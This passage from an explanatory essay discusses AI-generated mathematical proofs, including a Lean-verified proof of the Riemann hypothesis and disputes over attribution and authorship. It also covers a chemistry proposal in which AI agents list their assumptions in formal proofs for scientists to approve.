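Checking that a proof is valid does not show whether somebody proved the same result decades ago, as had happened with several of Erdős's problems. Nobody needed a specialist to know that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new, but for less famous theorems a specialist may have to check.

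Credit is harder still to judge, because it depends on where the ideas came from. The August release, which began with new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions, set off a dispute about attribution. Within days, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some mathematicians objected to OpenAI's approach. A kernel checks whether each line of a proof is valid, but it does not check whether the proof acknowledges the work it relies on.

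One example from the audit is Chapter 5, which gives new lower limits on the work needed to compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. All three assessments of the proofs were favourable. But two of the general methods were already standard, and the arguably new part was how the model adapted them to the permanent. Telling the new parts from the standard ones requires someone who knows the literature, and there may be no such person for a claim that spans several fields.

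Mathematicians also disagree about whose name belongs on a proof. The paper on unit distances lists only "OpenAI" as its author, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). Most publishers do not accept an AI tool as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. OpenAI accepts responsibility for the correctness of the ten results but argues that naming human authors for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how it was produced. Both positions are reasonable. A reader with questions about such a proof can write to the company, but no person there devised the argument.

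### Understanding after the verdict

By 21 November mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but could not yet explain why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems and dated two days after the announcement. The guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and some estimates. However, it only reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so readers have to rely on the Lean proof for the hardest part.

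On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Six checkers accepted it. A week later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that still leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. The argument was quickly becoming readable, but two weeks after the announcement none of these accounts gave people all of it.

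A formal proof helps people divide this work. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. Two checkers separately confirmed that a certain estimate about prime numbers implies the hypothesis, without having to consider how Alpöge and Claude had proved the estimate. A specialist in one component can study it and rely on the kernel for the rest. The kernel checks that each component supplies exactly what the next one needs, which removes the main weakness of a panel whose members each know one part.

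The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must also be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. They concede that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, which is a point in favour of the kernel. Their definition does not make the theorem any less certain, but it shows what is missing when mathematicians want to use the method on another problem. In the terms used earlier, the community had verified the Riemann hypothesis but not yet understood it.

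### Formal reasoning about data

In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026), three chemists in Moscow propose a similar check for chemistry. Lean can check what follows from a set of assumptions, but scientific conclusions also depend on unwritten conventions. The chemists' example is that 40 plus 40 can equal 100 in a gym, because the bar holding the weights also weighs something.

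In one system, an AI agent proposes a mathematical model and lists every assumption it needs. It then writes a Lean proof that the answer follows from these assumptions. Once Lean accepts the proof, a scientist reviews the assumptions and the conclusion, and the agent has to revise its work if the scientist rejects any of them.

In one task, the agent had to find the chance that the next ball drawn from a box of 50 would be black, after someone had drawn ten balls, all black. Among similar boxes, the average share of black balls is 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One common choice for how the shares are distributed gives about 82%. The chance would be slightly higher if the person had put each ball back. Neither the distribution nor the rule for drawing is in the data, so the scientist has to approve both.

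The other tasks concerned the fish in a lake, the best moment to salt a pot of water and the cooling of a cup of coffee. Two agents, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each solved all four tasks. Across the eight final proofs, the scientists had to read 292 of the 2,277 lines, or about 13%. That is much less to read, but all the problems were simple and familiar. Medvedev and colleagues did not test whether a scientist would notice a plausible but wrong assumption, and scientists must be able to read Lean to check the proofs this way.

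The method could expose some errors that a panel would miss. In the earlier example of dust, bacteria and rainfall, nobody had asked whether every bacterium makes water freeze. Lean would not accept the argument until the agent wrote down that assumption, and a reviewer would then see it.

A wrong assumption is a different problem, because Lean will reason from it just as faithfully. Suppose, with an invented energy, that a predicted crystal contains equal numbers of two similar metals. A calculation shows that the ordered arrangement has an energy 20 millielectronvolts per metal atom lower than a random mixture. Someone could derive two conclusions about a crystal made at 1,000 kelvin:

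- **Assumption A:** the arrangement with the lower energy forms. The ordered crystal is lower by 20, so the product is ordered.
- **Assumption B:** the arrangement with the lower *free energy* forms, which is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy (a measure of how many ways the atoms can be arranged). For a random mixture of equal parts, this second term is about 60 millielectronvolts per atom at 1,000 kelvin. The mixture's free energy is therefore 20 − 60 = −40, compared with 0 for the ordered crystal, so the product is disordered.

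Lean would accept both derivations because each conclusion follows from its assumption, but they cannot both describe the crystal. Chemists know from thermodynamics and experiment that assumption B is better for a hot furnace. The proof from assumption A reveals nothing about the material, and adding formal steps to it would not help.

The two assumptions contradict each other when combined with the calculated energies and the fact that only one arrangement forms. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so if a reviewer approved both assumptions, an agent could prove that the crystal is a superconductor, and every checker would accept the proof. A scientist therefore has to judge the assumptions as a set as well as one at a time.

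The scientist could choose here because heat and disorder are familiar. For a crystal whose bonding nobody has seen before, the doubtful assumption would be the new idea itself, and no expert would have grounds to approve or reject it. A laboratory could still make the compound and look for the X-ray peak that only the ordered arrangement produces.
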